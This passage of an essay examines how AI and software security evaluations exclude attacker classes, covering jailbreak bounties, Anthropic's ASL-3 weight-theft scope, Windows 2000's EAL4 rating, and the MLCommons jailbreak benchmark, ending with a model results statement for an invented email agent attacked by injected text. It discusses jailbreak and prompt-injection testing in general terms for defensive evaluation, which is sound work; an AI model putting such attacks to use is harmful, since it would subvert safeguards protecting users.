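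An exclusion can be honest and still leave users exposed. Its timing, the reasons given for it and whether the headline result reflects it are mostly evidence of the developer's honesty. To judge whether users are safe, it is more useful to know whether other defenses cover the excluded attacks and how easily attackers can switch to them.

### Four earlier cases

The table applies the tests to exclusions from earlier sections. Each column covers one excluded class.

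| Test | Large image changes | Text-only attacks (FIDES) | Narrow jailbreaks (2025 bounty) | Attackers who adapt (static attack sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set before the results? | Yes | Partly: the design left replies unchecked, but the removals came after the runs | Mostly: Anthropic set aside one full success afterwards | Yes |
| Reason about attackers or harm? | Partly: small changes keep the right label, but few real attackers face the limit | Partly: users can check advice, but restricting replies would also cost usefulness | Yes: a novice needs many reliable answers | No: fixed lists are cheap and repeatable |
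| Measured and reported? | Seldom by the defenders | Yes, though mixed with other removed cases | Yes, by number of questions answered | Seldom by the defenders |
| Scope in the headline? | Often, but many papers also cited security | No | Yes | Seldom |
| Covered by something else? | Usually not | By the user, if the application marks untrusted text | Partly, by monitoring | Usually not |
| Cost of switching | Very low | Low, if false advice serves the attacker's purpose | High for a novice, low for an expert with one question | Low for a skilled attacker |

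Excluding narrow jailbreaks is the most legitimate of the three exclusions, as long as the attacker of concern really is a novice. Excluding attackers who adapt is the least legitimate, because it is a sensible way to save money on testing but has no basis in how attackers behave. Whether it is legitimate to exclude text-only attacks depends on how much harm false advice could do in the application.

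### ASL-3 and the attackers it leaves out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Some guard against misuse through the product, mainly by universal jailbreaks. The rest guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who has the weights can run the model on other computers without Anthropic's filters and monitoring.

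The security standard asks whether Anthropic is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees are in scope, and so are state programs that attack widely without singling out a target. Three groups are out of scope:

- state programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack techniques or through a compromised insider;
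- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing;
- insiders who have access to systems that process the weights, or who can request it for a limited time.

The standard excludes the state programs and the ten groups on the grounds that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do damage, which further testing "should confirm." ASL-3 is for models that might help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a weapon, and a state weapons program presumably already has better scientists. In March 2025, Anthropic added a separate threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs, according to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026). The reason for the exclusion no longer holds once a model reaches that threshold.

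Even below that level, the reason for excluding states is incomplete. A state might steal a model for its commercial value and then leak it or pass it on, and the model could then reach the amateurs the standard addresses.

The insider exclusion is harder to defend. Anthropic widened it on May 14, 2025, about a week before announcing that it was activating ASL-3. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Under the standard, an engineer with no hacking skill counts as a sophisticated insider if he can request access to a system that processes the weights. Anthropic calls the change a minor revision, but that depends on how many employees can request such access, and the standard doesn't include that number.

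Anthropic argued that theft contributes little to the risk from amateur weapon-makers. Yet it warned in its ASL-3 report that stolen weights could allow the persistent, unrestricted use that is central to its threat model. If theft mattered so little, it would also be unclear why criminal hackers are in scope. Anthropic narrowed the standard just before declaring that it met it. The timing doesn't prove that it would have failed the older standard, but Anthropic should expect suspicion.

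The two exclusions also differ in how easily an attacker can move from an included category to an excluded one. A criminal gang can't become a state, but it can bribe or threaten an employee with the right access, and Anthropic lists coercing employees among the attack routes it considered. Some of its controls cover part of this gap. Anyone who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval. The company has also begun to limit how fast data can leave its secure systems, so that copying something as large as a model would take long enough to notice. These controls apply to excluded insiders as well as included ones. The report describes simulated attacks on the company but gives no results, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

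The short descriptions vary in accuracy. The report's abstract refers to protection against "non-state threat actors" without mentioning that insiders and the ten well-resourced groups are excluded. One part of Anthropic's policy uses similar words. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company's public announcement, states that the controls "aim to prevent the theft of model weights" and puts the exclusions in a footnote. The standard's own phrase, "most attackers", is just as short and much more accurate.

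The justification has since changed. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the ASL-3 protections as the company's own plan. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, but Anthropic states that it can't commit to this alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an account of the February 2026 rewrite, cites the research organization RAND for the view that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible". That may well be true, and it is an honest reason not to promise such protection. But it concerns the limits of defense and, unlike the original justification, doesn't suggest that a theft would do little harm.

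### Windows 2000 and the friendly user

The scope of the second case was public from the start. In October 2002, Windows 2000 passed an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of computer products. Evaluators check a product against a protection profile, a list of requirements for products of that kind, and award an assurance level from 1 to 7 based on how much confidence their examination justifies. Windows 2000 received level 4, known as EAL4.

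An evaluation assurance level (EAL) means little without the protection profile behind it. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro imagines a buyer who needs software that paints the screen black. A developer could get an EAL4 rating for software that very reliably paints it red.

The profile for Windows 2000 was the National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). It assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and protects against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. The agency wrote that the profile was not for situations with determined, well-funded attackers. The profile assumes that any other system on the network has the same management and security rules, which rules out the open internet. It derives its requirements from an organization's rules and lists no specific threats.

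The official US report on the evaluation, the National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), describes the expected setting as "a relatively benign environment". It also says users are "not expected to be trustworthy" and may try to get around the controls, although the profile includes the assumption that they will cooperate. The evaluation therefore covered snooping by colleagues but not serious attacks.

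Microsoft (2002) announced a certification "for the broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system" without mentioning the profile or its assumptions about users. The claim had some basis, because the evaluation also covered features outside the profile, such as virtual private networks and single sign-on. But these scenarios were ways of using Windows, and a reader could easily have mistaken them for attacks it had withstood.

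eWeek's *Windows 2000 Passes Security Test* reports that Microsoft's Craig Mundie told journalists that anyone running Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 had exactly the system that the evaluators had tested. That was nearly right, since the evaluated version also included one extra fix. But a customer who connected it to the internet had the same software in a setting the profile excluded.

Microsoft gave administrators a clearer account. *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security* repeated the assumptions and told administrators to make sure that their environment met them. Installers could therefore learn the system's scope, but the people who decided to buy it may have read only the announcement.

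Shapiro summarized the profile bluntly: don't connect the machine to the internet, don't run email, and don't install software from anyone you can't trust completely. He also conceded that it was the most complete operating-system profile then available, and that commercial Unix-based systems, including Linux, were no better. If there was no stricter profile to pick, Microsoft can hardly have picked this one to hide a weakness peculiar to Windows.

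Shapiro, who was developing a rival research operating system, was less fair about the work behind the rating. He wrote that EAL4 doesn't require evaluators to examine the software at all. According to the National Information Assurance Partnership, the evaluators ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations and added tests of their own. Most of the testing, though, checked whether the security functions worked as specified, not whether a skilled attacker could break in. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that people often misunderstand and overstate what such a rating shows about a product's security.

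The profile defines its scope as a setting with a "moderate level of risk". Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called the word "moderate" very unfortunate and saw it as part of a tendency toward "grade inflation" in the Common Criteria.

This exclusion passes the test of timing, since the profile was three years older than the result. Its reason was also sound for a closed government network with guarded rooms and vetted staff, but it was false for an office on the internet, where an outside attacker could enter the excluded class without effort. The certificate was therefore good evidence for some customers and almost none for others, who could not tell the difference from the announcement. The profile remained valid until December 2009, according to sec-certs' *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d*.

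### What medical trials can teach

Chouldechova and colleagues use medical trials to show the limits of comparing success rates. In their example, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the usual one. That is a fact about those patients. Claiming that future patients will also do better requires an inference from the sample to a wider population. Claiming that the treatment is superior requires even more, because that also depends on side effects, cost and whether patients can get it.

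Exclusions hardly affect a description of a security result, but they can invalidate inferences and judgments based on it. "The attack worked in 2 of 100 runs" describes the runs. "Attackers like these will succeed about 2% of the time" is an inference, and "this defense makes the agent safe" is a judgment that also depends on how much harm attacks could do and how much usefulness the agent loses.

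Chouldechova and colleagues' recommendations for attack tests don't cover dropped cases, but CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomized trials, does. It calls for a diagram showing how many people researchers assessed, assigned to each treatment, lost along the way and analyzed, with reasons for the losses. Many trials also analyze patients in the group they started in, even if they stop taking the drug, because people who stop often differ from people who continue. Failed runs raise the same problem in attack tests, and a small diagram of runs planned, completed, removed and counted would show readers how much the result depends on them.

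The comparison has its limits. A disease doesn't read the trial report and look for patients whom the researchers excluded.

### Paired tests and stated scope

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put several of these ideas into practice. MLCommons is a consortium that develops shared benchmarks for AI. Its researchers sent 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, to eight models with downloadable weights. They sent each request once as it stood and again in disguised forms, using known jailbreak techniques, and applied the same standard of judgment to every answer. They call the difference the Resilience Gap:

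$$\mathrm{RG} = \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

NVR is the share of answers that do not violate the standard. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. Without the baseline, a reader might have attributed all 18.65% to the jailbreaks.

The pairing also shows that the average hides a difference between smaller and larger models. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the average weights every model equally, the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues don't take this as proof of robustness, because the models may have misunderstood the disguised requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, and the judge may have made mistakes.

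The researchers give an unusually complete account of what they left out. The test covers single text prompts from an attacker with no inside access, and excludes longer conversations, images and agents. They dropped one of 12 attacks from the analysis because their automated judge couldn't handle it properly. They also dropped the category of specialized advice because the standard only requires a disclaimer for it, and someone using a jailbreak has already decided to ignore disclaimers. The panel shrank from ten models to eight when a hosting company changed its service. They disclose that one of the tested models had helped to generate an attack, and calculate the largest effect this could have had on that model's result.

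The researchers selected requests that had already drawn unsafe answers from at least two of 12 models, and attack settings that worked best on three development models. The 11.08% is therefore not the rate at which these models misbehave in ordinary use. The researchers keep the list of attacks secret so that developers can't train against it, and withhold each model's results by type of harm because they can't yet give proper margins of error. So outsiders have to trust the researchers, or the auditors they admit, about much of the detail.

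Maple and colleagues argue that a benchmark meant for buyers or regulators must state why it includes or excludes each attack and type of harm, and what it does not cover. They also want readers to consider a model's usefulness alongside its safety.

The UK AI Security Institute, in its 2025 guidance on evaluating safeguards against misuse, asks developers to start by stating what the safeguards must achieve and against which attackers. They then describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan how to reassess them after release, and argue that all this is sufficient. Developers who follow that order write down their exclusions before they have any results to protect. Reassessment matters just as much, because an exclusion that was reasonable for one model can be unreasonable for the next, as with the exclusion of state attackers under ASL-3.

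### A model results line

For an invented email agent, a results statement that meets these standards might read:

> With the defense on, attackers got the agent to take a forbidden action in 9 of 120 scenarios (7.5%; 95% interval 3% to 14%), compared with 66 of 120 (55%) with it off. The attackers knew how the defense worked, could plant text in emails but not in attachments, and had 100 tries per scenario. Testers planned 125 scenarios but dropped five from both counts because the mail server crashed before the agent read the attack. If all five attacks had succeeded with the defense on, the rate would have been 11.2%. A script inspected the mailbox after every run, and two people read all the counted successes and 200 randomly chosen failures. They found no missed successes among those failures. These figures exclude text-only attacks, which succeeded in 18 of 30 scenarios in a separate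 test. The agent completed 164 of 200 ordinary tasks with the defense on and 176 with it off.

That is too long for a headline. A one-sentence version could be "Attackers who knew the defense triggered forbidden actions in 7.5% of scenarios, with 100 tries at each; this figure excludes text-only attacks."
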